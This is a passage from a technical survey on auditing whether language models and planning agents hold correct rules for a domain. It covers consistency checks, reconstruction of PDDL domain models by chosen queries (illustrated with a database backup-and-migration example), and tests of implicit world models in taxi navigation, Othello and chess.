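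The objection still has some force. On the logic task, all the models Wu and colleagues tested did better when more of the premises were true in the real world, although that makes no difference to what follows from them. From one wrong answer, an auditor can't distinguish a model that resists a premise from one that accepts it and reasons badly. For a company whose own rules are unusual, either is a reason for caution. (A model may also answer correctly under a new rule and then ignore it in a plan, which takes a different test to find out.)

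### Relations that must hold between answers

An auditor can score a counterfactual probe only by knowing whether the change should affect the answer. A consistency probe doesn't require this knowledge. It is a set of questions whose answers constrain one another, so a contradiction means that at least one answer is wrong, and the auditor can detect it without a reference answer.

For planning, several such constraints follow from what a precondition, an effect and a plan are:

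- If the model says that an action is possible, every precondition it has listed for that action must hold.
- If it predicts the state after two actions, the result must match what it predicts one action at a time.
- If it judges a plan valid, it must not judge any step of that plan impossible at the point where the step comes.
- Rewording a question, or listing the same facts in another order, must not change the answer.

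The first relation is also useful in reverse. If every listed precondition holds and the model's answer is still that the action is impossible, either that answer is wrong or the list is incomplete. An auditor could use this check to find a missing precondition without having thought of it beforehand.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the general form. Let *f* be the model and *x*₁, *x*₂, … the questions. A check consists of a relation *P* between questions and a relation *Q* between answers, chosen so that whenever *P* holds for the questions, *Q* holds for their true answers. A consistent model satisfies

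*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⟹ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …).

If *P* holds and the model's answers violate *Q*, they can't all be true. The check does not show which one is false.

The auditor should ask each question in a separate conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answers can repeat them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked for related probabilities both in separate conversations and within one, and they treat agreement within one conversation as the weaker test. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the auditor should ask some questions several times with identical wording. Fluri and colleagues did this with forecasting questions and found that random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies between paraphrases.

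### Three questions about one backup

Consider a model that knows what `resume_writes` does when asked about it directly but overlooks the effect in a longer schedule. The auditor asks three questions, and each time wants to know which facts are true at the end:

1. Writes have stopped and the backup is current. The team resumes writes.
2. The situation is the one the model gave in answer to question 1. The team stops writes.
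3. Writes have stopped and the backup is current. The team resumes writes and later stops them again.

The old schema is in place throughout. The table shows this model's answers, those of a model that makes the mistake everywhere, and the correct answers under the true rules.

| Question | Mistake only in longer schedules | Mistake everywhere | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | `backup_current` | none |
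| 2 | `writes_stopped` | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` | `writes_stopped` |
| 3 | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` | `writes_stopped`, `backup_current` | `writes_stopped` |
| Do 2 and 3 agree? | no | yes | yes |

Questions 2 and 3 end at the same moment, so their answers must agree. If they don't, even an auditor who has never seen the rules can tell that at least one of the three answers is wrong. The contradiction also gives the auditor a reason to ask the database administrator whether a backup is still current after the shop has reopened and closed again. Consistency probes like this can be quite useful to a company with no written domain model, because they reduce a vague worry about backups to one question that someone can answer.

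### How often models contradict themselves

Fluri and colleagues developed their checks for questions that people cannot grade. One system they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Turning the board around does not change the value of a position without pawns or castling, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, Leela's evaluations before and after the turn differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). In one case, its estimate of the chance of winning changed by 69 percentage points. Even a beginner can see that these evaluations conflict, although no person could say which is right.

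The researchers also asked GPT-4 for forecasts. For 11% of the questions, its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. Its answers also showed large inconsistencies in 12.5% of cases when the researchers reworded a question, and in 16% when they asked about a quantity that can only move one way over time, such as a sporting record. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, which requires P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*) to equal P(*B* | *A*) P(*A*). GPT-4 violated it badly in 59% of cases.

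When the researchers told GPT-4 to also work out the opposite question before answering, large violations of consistency between opposite questions fell from 11% to 3%. But large violations rose from 12.5% to 17% for reworded questions and from 59% to 69% for Bayes' rule. A vendor could likewise train a model to pass the checks the vendor expects, so an auditor should keep some checks secret.

Later models are better at this kind of reasoning but still contradict themselves. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally violated Bayes' rule when they updated their beliefs without written reasoning, and that reasoning and the ability to run code greatly improved the results. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. The model's forecasts still broke the rule about opposites, did not add up to 100% across all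 possible outcomes, and sometimes gave a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it.

These rates don't carry over to planning, because forecasts are probabilities and most planning questions have definite answers. Contradictions were probably common in planning too, at least in 2024. In the tests by Kokel and colleagues, GPT-4o was much better at judging single actions than at listing all the possible ones, so if it had been asked about each action in turn, its answers would presumably have contradicted many of its own lists.

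### Consistent and wrong

The model that makes the stale-backup mistake everywhere passes the three-question test, and it would pass any other test built from the same relations. It answers exactly like a planner whose domain file lacks the line `(not (backup_current))` in `resume_writes`. The relations follow from the definitions of preconditions, effects and plans, so they hold for answers computed from any domain file. All of the nearly 14 billion possible files for the migration domain would pass. A perfect score therefore means that one file could have produced all the answers, but it doesn't rule out any of the possible files.

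Fluri and colleagues warn that finding no contradictions does not mean there are no errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) compared models on ten relations and found that more consistent models were generally more accurate, with correlations above 0.9 for some relations. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them more consistent did not make them more accurate, so forecasting skill seems to produce consistency rather than the other way around.

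Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's conflicting forecasts. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. A language model with no special training for the task removed every inconsistency they measured but made the score 4% worse. Their own method, which trains a model to weigh the reasoning behind each forecast, left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistencies but improved the score by 9%, so choosing between the two methods by consistency alone would have given the less accurate forecasts.

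An auditor can make it harder for a model to repeat a mistake consistently by asking about more facts. Suppose the auditor has defined "current" as "holds all the data entered so far", and asks whether the five o'clock backup contains an order that a customer placed at eight. If the model answers no but still calls the backup current at midnight, it has contradicted the definition. This check depends on the definition, which is a small piece of a written domain model that someone at the company had to get right.

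Even then, a model may assume that the company copies new entries to the backup as they arrive. It will then answer that the eight o'clock order is in the backup and that the backup is current. Those answers would be right at many companies but are wrong at this one, and someone has to look at how this company's backups work to find that out.

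## Reconstructing a domain model from answers to chosen queries

Any of the 14 billion possible migration domains could produce consistent answers, but the content of the answers rules out most of them. For example, if a model answers that the backup is out of date after writes resume, an auditor can discard every domain file in which the backup stays current. With well-chosen questions, the auditor can keep discarding files until one is left, and then read it. Verma and colleagues automated this process in the Agent Interrogation Algorithm. The file it produces describes the agent's rules, whether or not they are correct, so an agent that wrongly treats the backup as current after writes resume should yield a file with the same mistake.

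### What a query contains

The auditor first supplies a vocabulary, a list of facts with a test for each. For `backup_current`, the test could compare the backup with the database. The algorithm also needs the names of the agent's actions and a simulator in which the agent can carry them out safely, such as a test copy of the shop's systems. The agent doesn't have to know the vocabulary or be able to describe its own rules.

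A query consists of a starting state and a plan. The agent carries out the plan in the simulator as far as it can, and the answer gives the number of steps completed and the resulting state. For example, the auditor might start with all three facts false and give the plan `stop_writes`, `migrate`. Under the true rules, the agent completes one step and ends with writes stopped.

That query cannot reveal the stale-backup mistake, because its answer is the same under the correct and mistaken domains. The auditor needs a distinguishing query, one whose answer differs between two candidate domain models. The simplest is the single action `resume_writes`, starting with writes stopped and the backup current, after which `backup_current` is still true only in the mistaken domain. If the simulator can only start with all three facts false, the shortest distinguishing query is `stop_writes`, `take_backup`,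 `resume_writes`. If nobody can observe whether the backup is current, the five-step plan from the beginning of the migration example still distinguishes the two domains, because the agent completes four steps under the correct rules and all five under the mistaken ones.

### Two queries for seven possibilities

The table shows what each of the seven combinations of precondition and effect predicts for `resume_writes` and `backup_current`.

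| `resume_writes` requires the backup to be | Effect on the backup | Result if it starts current | Result if it starts out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| current | makes it out of date | out of date | not possible |
| current | none | current | not possible |
| out of date | makes it current | not possible | current |
| out of date | none | not possible | out of date |
| either | makes it current | current | current |
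| either | makes it out of date | out of date | out of date |
| either | none | current | out of date |

No two combinations predict the same pair of results, so two queries are enough to find the right one. Both times, an agent that follows the true rules ends with an out-of-date backup, while an agent with the stale-backup mistake leaves the backup as it was.

The same reasoning makes 14 billion candidates manageable. The migration domain has only 32 one-step cases, and every longer plan is a chain of them, so the answers to those 32 cases determine the answer to every query. The auditor needs to ask about only 16 of them. Each action takes four queries: one in a state where the action is possible, and one with each of the three facts reversed in turn. All four actions are possible when writes are stopped, the backup is current and the old schema is in place, so the auditor can use that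 starting state for every action. The 16 answers single out one domain model among the 14 billion.

This shortcut requires a simulator that can be set to any state, including states that never arise in practice. It also requires the auditor to already know, for each action, a state in which that action is possible. In larger domains, both requirements may fail, and the algorithm then has to search for a way to reach informative states.

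### How the algorithm finds its queries

The algorithm starts from a domain model in which every entry is undecided. Each entry specifies how one fact appears, if at all, in the preconditions or the effects of one action, so the migration domain has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 entries. The algorithm takes one entry at a time and makes three variants of the model. In the first, the action requires the fact to be true (or, for an effect, makes it true). In the second, the action requires the fact to be false (or makes it false). The third leaves the fact out. For each pair of variants, the algorithm looks for a distinguishing query, has the agent run it, and discards any variant whose answer doesn't match the agent's.

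Discarding a variant also removes every complete domain model that contains it. An answer showing that `migrate` does not require an *out-of-date* backup rules out two of the seven combinations for that action and fact, which eliminates two-sevenths of the candidate models, or nearly four billion.

The algorithm finds distinguishing queries by giving a classical planner a problem with two copies of every fact, one for each variant. Each action updates each copy by that variant's rules. The goal is to make the two copies of some fact differ, or to reach an action that only one variant allows. For the correct and mistaken migration domains, the copies match after `stop_writes` and `take_backup`, but the copies of the backup fact differ after `resume_writes`, so those three steps become the query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planning problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing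 query exists.

Sometimes the agent can't carry out the query. Before the algorithm has worked out what `take_backup` requires, it may produce a plan that takes a backup while customers are still writing. The agent stops at that step, and the failure doesn't show which variant is right. The algorithm then looks for a stored state in which the agent can take a backup and compares it with the failed state one fact at a time until it finds the unmet precondition.

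An auditor could have a second language model choose the questions instead, but in 2025 tests language models were not very good at this. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe et al., 2025) compared models with 42 people in a game based on Battleship and found that many of the models struggled to ask informative questions. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o could work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations from examples. With random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a statistical method kept improving. GPT-4o did improve when it could choose its own tests. Newer models are probably better at both tasks, but a planner provably finds a distinguishing query if there is one.

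### How many queries it takes

Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on agents that used hidden PDDL files from ten competition domains. The table shows four of these domains. The facts are general patterns, such as "this package is in this truck". The number of entries is an upper limit because some facts don't fit some actions.

| Domain | Actions | Facts | Entries, at most | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
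| Gripper | 3 | 5 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 4 | 9 | 72 | 48 |
| Logistics | 6 | 18 | 216 | 68 |
| Freecell | 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 535 |

The Gripper domain alone allows up to 7¹⁵ candidate models, nearly five trillion. No query in these tests needed a plan of more than three steps. The computer took milliseconds per query in most domains and about two seconds in Freecell, a card game.

The researchers also tried two simulated games whose states are pictures, and wrote programs to recognize each fact in them. The algorithm recovered the correct rules of both games, using an average of 201 queries for Sokoban and 252 for Doors. Doors has only two actions and ten facts, so a domain's size does not always predict how many queries the algorithm needs.

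They compared the algorithm with FAMA, a program that learns a domain model from recorded action sequences. FAMA sometimes came close to the right model sooner, but its accuracy then fluctuated, which made it hard to know when to stop. Recordings can mislead because any fact that happens to hold whenever an action occurs looks like a precondition. If a company has always notified its users before migrating, its records can't show whether `migrate` requires this, but an auditor who can choose the queries can try a migration without the notice.

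### What the guarantee covers

Two domain models are functionally equivalent if they give the same answer to every query. Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes and that every domain model it returns is functionally equivalent to the agent's. Functional equivalence is stricter than the equivalence D-VAL checks, because the models must agree on every step of every plan that a query can contain, not only on which problems they can solve.

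Functionally equivalent files can still list different preconditions. Suppose one version of `migrate` requires stopped writes and a current backup, and another requires only a current backup. From the usual start, with all three facts false, the backup is never current while customers are writing, so the two versions allow the same plans. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues collected up to 60 starting states per domain by having the agent take random actions. In the migration domain, random actions from the usual start would never reach a state where only one version allows `migrate`, so the algorithm would return both. The difference starts to matter when the company begins copying new entries to the backup as they arrive. The backup then stays current while customers are writing, and the version that requires only a current backup allows a migration during that time.

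The proof holds only if the agent's rules have the form of a simple PDDL file, with fixed lists of preconditions and effects for each action, and the auditor's vocabulary can express them. An action must also have the same result whenever it is taken in the same state. Finally, the answers must be right, so the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

### Retesting after an update

An agent's rules can change when its developer updates it, and repeating the full set of queries after each update takes many queries in a large domain. Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, start from the domain model of the old version and a short recording of the new one. Their method identifies which entries in the model may have changed and queries only those.

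New abilities are easier to notice than lost ones. If the updated agent does something the old domain model forbids, the entries involved need retesting. Lost abilities leave less evidence because an agent doesn't usually attempt what it can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues give the example of a rover that used to collect rock samples on half a battery and now needs a full one. To detect such changes, they have the agent find the shortest possible plans. If a new plan is longer than the shortest one the old rules allowed, some action has probably become more restricted.

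In six competition domains, they changed half of the entries and gave the method a recording of just ten actions. For Rovers, it needed 61 queries, while the full interrogation needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. For Blocksworld, it needed 11 and the full interrogation needed 40. But the method retests an entry only if there is a reason to in the recording, so it misses some changes. When more than half of the entries had changed, its accuracy was still at least 70% in five of the six domains, whereas the full interrogation always ended with the correct model.

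Language models change often, so retesting matters for them too, but the method would need adapting. A language model has no setting that guarantees the shortest plan, so an extra step may be ordinary caution rather than a sign of a new precondition. A recording of ten routine steps may also never include reopening the shop after a backup, and the method would then not retest that effect. Repeating all the queries is safer for a domain as small as the migration example.

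### Giving the agent a goal instead of a plan

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm needs a list of the agent's actions, which for some agents is not very informative. The actions of a program that plays a video game are keystrokes, but its owner wants to know whether it can defeat the monster. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021), in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, give the agent random tasks and record the states it passes through. They translate these states into the user's vocabulary and treat each change visible in that vocabulary as a candidate capability, such as going from "monster alive and next to the player" to "monster defeated". They then query the agent to learn each capability's conditions and effects.

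These queries give the agent a starting state and a goal state but let it choose how to get there, and the answer is whether it reached the goal. The researchers prove that the resulting descriptions match what the agent can do if the game is deterministic and fully visible, the vocabulary can express the capabilities, and the agent can move between any two situations that look the same in that vocabulary. In a user study, people given the descriptions predicted the agent's behaviour faster and more accurately than people given only its basic actions.

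A failure is harder to interpret here than when the query prescribes the actions. In tests on four games, agents with fixed, hand-written strategies failed many of these queries because the requested route didn't match their strategy, even though the moves themselves were possible. For a language model, though, a goal has the advantage that the model's own assumptions affect what it does. An auditor can describe a backup at five and an evening of trading, ask for a migration at midnight, and see whether the plan includes a second backup. (Other methods infer an agent's estimates of how likely outcomes are from its choices between goals.)

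### Actions with random outcomes

*Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) extends the approach to actions with several possible outcomes. Its example is a café robot that, when it tries to pick up an item, succeeds 70% of the time, runs out of charge 20% of the time, and otherwise does nothing. A fixed plan may stop making sense after an unexpected outcome, so each query is a policy, which specifies an action for every state that could come up. The agent runs the policy several times. The method first learns which outcomes are possible and then estimates their probabilities from how often they occur.

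With enough repetitions, the estimates approach the true probabilities if the vocabulary is complete and the auditor can tell an action's outcomes apart from at least one state. The experiments repeated each query five times. An outcome that occurs one time in ten has a 59% chance of not appearing in a given set of five, although other queries that use the same action give it more chances to appear. The method learned accurate models of five simulated agents, including the café robot, and needed at most 4% as many samples as one version of GLIB, an earlier exploration method, in the experiments that compared them. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) also extends capability discovery to settings with random outcomes.

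### Carrying out a query or predicting its result

It matters a great deal whether a language model carries out a query or only predicts what would happen. If a query requires a coding agent to run `resume_writes` on a test copy of the shop, the auditor learns what reopening the shop does to the backup. The agent's assumption about backups does not affect the result, because the query specifies the action and the simulator computes the outcome.

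Verma and colleagues note that one could instead ask an agent what it thinks would happen, and that the reconstructed model would then reflect the agent's "self-assessment". A language model can answer such questions without a simulator. The auditor can also describe any state, so the 16 one-step queries for the migration domain are easy to ask. The answers give a complete written domain model of the language model's stated assumptions, but the language model's plans might not follow those assumptions.

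An auditor with a simulator can execute the same queries that the language model answers by prediction. Any text-comparison tool can then list the differences between the domain model reconstructed from the simulator's results, which shows how the company's systems work, and the one reconstructed from the language model's predictions. For a language model with the stale-backup mistake, the only difference would be the missing line in `resume_writes`. The simulator has to enforce the company's rules as well as the database's. An ordinary test database will run `migrate` without any backup, so a domain model reconstructed from it wouldn't list the backup as a precondition. A company with a good simulator could also test every plan there before using it, and would then have less need of the reconstruction.

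### Answers that change from run to run

The Agent Interrogation Algorithm permanently discards a variant after a single answer that doesn't match, so one slip by a language model can eliminate the right variant. If a model gives its usual answer 98% of the time and its slips are independent, it has a 71% chance of answering Gripper's 17 queries without a slip. The chance falls to 38% for Blocksworld's 48 queries and to about 1 in 50,000 for Freecell's 535.

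Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer solves most of this problem. The chance of a wrong majority falls to less than 1 in 10,000 per question, so the chance of getting all of Blocksworld right is above 99%, but this takes 240 questions instead of 48. Repetition doesn't correct errors the model makes every time, such as losing track of the state in a long plan, which is another reason to prefer one-step queries.

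The methods for random outcomes were designed for randomness in the world, so they can misrepresent variation between a model's runs. Suppose a model answers in 70% of runs that reopening the shop makes the backup out of date, and in 30% that the backup stays current. A probabilistic domain model would record an effect that happens 70% of the time, but no run stated such a rule, and backups don't work that way. The auditor should keep the two answers separate and report how often each occurs.

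### Facts missing from the vocabulary

If the auditor's vocabulary doesn't include `backup_current`, no query can ask about it. Verma and colleagues prove in their 2023 work on random outcomes that, with an incomplete vocabulary, every precondition and effect in the learned model is real, but some may be missing. A reconstruction of the migration domain could correctly show that `migrate` requires stopped writes and puts the new schema in place, but it could not include anything about the backup.

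Inconsistent results from a simulator can expose a missing fact. If the simulator allows a migration one day and rejects the same migration another day, although the listed facts are identical, some unlisted fact must matter. A language model's verbal predictions may not show this inconsistency. When a description doesn't mention a backup, the model may assume there is a good one and give the same answer every time. It therefore makes sense to start with the open requests for preconditions and effects, and to add any plausible fact from the replies to the vocabulary before asking chosen queries.

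### A rule set that may not exist

The algorithm also assumes that the agent follows a fixed set of rules. A language model might say that a backup is out of date after an evening of trading but current after the shop has been open for five minutes, or change its answer if the shop sells shoes. No file with three facts and four actions fits such answers. The algorithm may produce a file anyway, because it uses each answer to eliminate variants and reuses stored answers rather than asking again.

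An auditor can check the file on questions that weren't used to build it. In the migration domain, 16 of the 32 one-step cases are enough to build a file, which leaves 16 to test its predictions. The test is demanding because each case has nine possible answers (one of the eight states, or "not possible"), so there are 9³² ways to answer all 32, about 3 × 10³⁰, and only 14 billion fit any domain file. A language model that gives all 16 predicted answers is almost certainly answering as if it followed the file, at least for questions worded that way. If many of its answers differ from the predictions, the auditor should treat the file as a rough summary and look at which cases don't fit.

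### Experiments with language-model agents

No published test seems to have used the Agent Interrogation Algorithm to recover the rules behind a language model's plans. The closest successor, *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), gives the growing use of foundation models, which include large language models, as a reason for the work. Its method creates test tasks by Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The method then eliminates candidate models that don't fit the results, leaving a PDDL-style description of what the system can do, under which conditions, and with what probabilities.

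Two studies from August 2026 reconstruct models of language-model agents, but from recordings rather than chosen queries. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, ran a security-testing agent 20 times on each of 12 tasks and summarized the runs for each task as a network of states with probabilities. The agent's behavior varied a good deal. At one point in one task, it already had what it needed, but it finished immediately in only 30% of cases and took unnecessary steps in the rest. Because the raw recordings consist of specific commands and free text, the researchers had a language model sort them into categories. Any distinction that the language model overlooks, such as that between a current and a stale backup, would also be missing from the network.

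Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built similar networks from twelve public collections of recordings. The networks had between 7 and 43 states and helped predict an agent's next step and spot runs that were likely to fail. But the researchers point out that nobody can identify the rules behind a set of recordings just from what an agent did, without examples of what it could not do. In one collection, a single network perfectly fitted the behaviour of four language models. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shaped its structure more than the choice of model did. Such a network can help a company monitor an agent, but it would not show which of the four models assumes that a backup stays current after the shop reopens.

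## Testing long action sequences against known rules

An auditor who has a written domain model can tell from the true rules which actions are possible at every point, without having to guess from recordings. The auditor can have a language model continue long action sequences and count the steps that break a rule. But the share of legal steps can be close to 100% even when the language model has the rules wrong.

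### Why legal next steps prove little

The company runs ten migrations a year, two of them with an evening's trading between backup and migration. A model with the stale-backup mistake plans the other eight correctly, in three steps each. For the two with trading in between, it proposes the five-step plan, but the true rules forbid its last step. As a result, 32 of the model's 34 steps (94%) are legal, even though both five-step plans are wrong.

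*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, picks a legal next move in more than 99% of states.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the rules right if, after every legal sequence, it allows exactly the next steps that the true rules allow. A model that almost always matches may still be far from the right rules, because a mistake may not show until several steps later. After `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `resume_writes`, the true rules and the mistaken rules allow the same two next actions, `stop_writes` and `resume_writes`. They differ on the two-step continuation `stop_writes`, `migrate`,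 which only the mistaken rules allow.

### Comparing continuations

Vafa and colleagues use this idea of continuations in their proposed tests. It comes from the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states. Two histories are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. The theorem shows that the smallest rule system for a domain has exactly one state for each group of equivalent histories. So for any two of its states, at least one continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other, though that continuation may be long.

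This gives two requirements for a model:

- After two histories that lead to the same state, it must allow the same continuations.
- After two histories that lead to different states, it must allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other, and it must be right about which.

The stale-backup mistake violates both. Under the true rules, `stop_writes` alone leads to the same state as `stop_writes`, `take_backup`, `resume_writes`, `stop_writes`. A model with the mistake allows `migrate` after the longer history but not after `stop_writes` alone. The sequence `stop_writes`, `take_backup` leads to a different state from the longer history because its backup is still current, but the model allows `migrate` after both.

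For the formal version, let *L*ᵂ(*q*) be the set of continuations that the true rules allow from state *q*, and *L*ᴹ(*s*) the set that the model accepts after history *s*. In the main experiments, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The first test, sequence compression, takes two histories *s*₁ and *s*₂ that lead to the same state and checks whether

*L*ᴹ(*s*₁) = *L*ᴹ(*s*₂).

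For each pair of histories, the test samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history. The pair fails if the model rejects any of them after the other history.

The second test, sequence distinction, takes histories that lead to different states *q*₁ and *q*₂. The boundary *B*ᵂ(*q*₁, *q*₂) is the set of continuations that are legal from *q*₁ but become illegal from *q*₂ exactly at their last step. Recall is the share of this boundary that the model gets right:

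|*B*ᵂ(*q*₁, *q*₂) ∩ (*L*ᴹ(*s*₁) \ *L*ᴹ(*s*₂))| / |*B*ᵂ(*q*₁, *q*₂)|.

Conversely, precision is the share of the boundary implied by the model's answers that actually separates the two states.

Both tests detect only facts that affect which actions are possible later. No action in the migration domain requires `schema_new` to be true or false, so a model that assumed `migrate` left the schema unchanged would pass. An auditor has to ask the model about such effects directly.

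### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, such as "east, north, north". The true domain model is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and one from random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn. The researchers could also decode the taxi's current intersection from the models' internal activations more than 90% of the time.

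The detour columns below show the share of complete routes that were valid. In the last column, each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random legal turn, after which the model had to navigate from the new position.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Same-state test passed | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
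| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the first model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Its training routes had about 40 turns, so only about a third of journeys would have included a detour at that rate. A single detour was apparently enough to make the model fail most of the time. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three in four turns were detours.

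The researchers also drew the street map that best fitted each model's routes. The maps contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. Random copying errors don't explain this, because true routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

One objection is that a model trained on shortest routes may reject a turn because it is a poor choice, even if the model has learned that the street exists. The probability threshold can't distinguish a poor choice from a street the model hasn't learned. The scores also depend heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk model's score on the same-state test from 46% to 99%, but cut its distinction recall from 100% to 11%. The detour results don't depend on a threshold, and they show that the first two models couldn't continue from many legal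 positions.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Models trained on the board game Othello showed a similar result. One trained on championship games passed the same-state test for almost no pairs of openings, while one trained on randomly generated games passed for 98% of pairs. The two had scored about equally on earlier tests. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games. Experts avoid most legal moves, so their games contain little evidence about what happens after a bad move.

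The third experiment used general language models available in 2024. The researchers gave them statements about how three people sit in three seats, such as "A is in seat 1", and asked whether another statement could still be true. When two different lists of statements leave the same arrangements possible, a model should give the same answers after both. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed this same-state test only 21% of the time. The best score on the test was 53%, for Qwen 1.5 110B. This version needs only written answers, so an auditor can use it on models whose probabilities are not available.

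### An opponent that looks for mistakes

Random detours expose errors only by chance. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) instead has the model play Black in chess against an opponent that makes only legal moves, but chooses them to try to get the model to make an illegal one.

Their formal definition of soundness uses *W*(*s*) for the set of legal moves after the sequence *s*, and *m*(*s*) for the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

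*m*(*s*) ∈ *W*(*s*) for every legal sequence *s* after which at least one move is possible.

A single counterexample disproves this. The definition doesn't require the model to be able to produce every legal move, an ability no method can guarantee from sample games alone.

The strongest opponent tries each of its legal moves *a* and looks at the probability *M* that the model would give to each reply *b*. It then plays the move after which the likeliest *illegal* reply has the highest probability:

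*a*\* = argmax over *a* ∈ *W*(*s*) of [ max over *b* ∉ *W*(*sa*) of *M*(*b* | *sa*) ].

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The models trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time in ordinary test games. Each opponent then played 1,000 games against each model, starting from openings in the model's training data, and none of the models was sound.

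The choice of opponent mattered a lot for one model, which was trained in the standard way on 10 million random games. In ordinary test games, 99.86% of its moves were legal.

| How the opponent chooses its legal moves | Games in which the model fails |
|---|---|
| The move the model itself would prefer | 17% |
| The legal move the model considers least likely | 52% |
| The move that most disturbs the board decoded from the model | 54% |
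| At random | 67% |
| The move that makes an illegal reply likeliest | 97% |

These figures also count games in which the model wrongly declared the game over. If only illegal moves are counted, the first figure is 6% and the last is 44.5%, still a sevenfold difference. Unlikely moves, which Vafa and colleagues used for their harder detours, exposed fewer errors here than random moves did, so choosing strange moves is different from searching for moves that cause errors.

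The models trained on good games looked safer. The strongest opponent beat the standard model trained on 16 million human games in just under 40% of games. But when the games began with 60 random legal moves, 30 by each player, the rate rose to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity think this is because the model's moves tend to lead back to familiar positions, where it makes few mistakes. Many models also became unreliable after move 150, the maximum length of their training games, although the rules of chess don't change at that point. Another 24 models with a different design, based on Meta's LLaMA, were not sound either.

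### A correct board that the model does not use

Reading the board from a model's activations may not replace such searches. Balogh and Jelasity trained a simple classifier, called a board decoder, to read the board this way. If the model chose its moves from the decoded board, an opponent that made the decoded board wrong should have caused many illegal moves. The opponent made the decoded board much less accurate, but it was often no better than random play at causing illegal moves.

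When the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move against this opponent, the move was also illegal on the decoded board about 86% of the time, so errors in the decoded board explain few of these illegal moves. Training the model and the decoder together made the decoded boards almost perfect but hardly improved soundness. The researchers conclude that in most of their models the decoded board had no causal role in the choice of moves. Similarly, finding `backup_current` in a model's activations would give an auditor only weak evidence that the model's plans depend on it.

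### Tests on large general models

The failure rates above don't carry over to general language models. The taxi and chess models were small, learned a single domain from sequences alone, and could not reason in words before answering. A general model's training data may include the rules of chess, and a user can put a domain's rules in the prompt. The argument about next steps still applies to general models, because it doesn't depend on how a model works.

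In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the moves of 10,000 real chess games, cut off after between 5 and 50 moves, and had it write down the resulting board. They then generated random four-move continuations that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether they were also legal on the true board. About 60% were for the shortest games, but only 1.5% were for the longest. GPT-4o's chance of producing a legal next move stayed near 100% at every length, so testing only the next move would have missed the errors in its boards.

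More recent models have the same weakness in unfamiliar positions, at least when they reason little. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 500 positions from well-known openings, 500 reached by random play, and 500 with randomly placed pieces. Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2%, 8% and 52% of these positions, respectively. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2%, 17% and 72%, though the last figure falls to 54% if answers that hit the length limit are excluded. Both models used their lowest reasoning settings. GPT-5 made markedly fewer illegal moves when it reasoned more, so an auditor should test a model with the settings the company will use.

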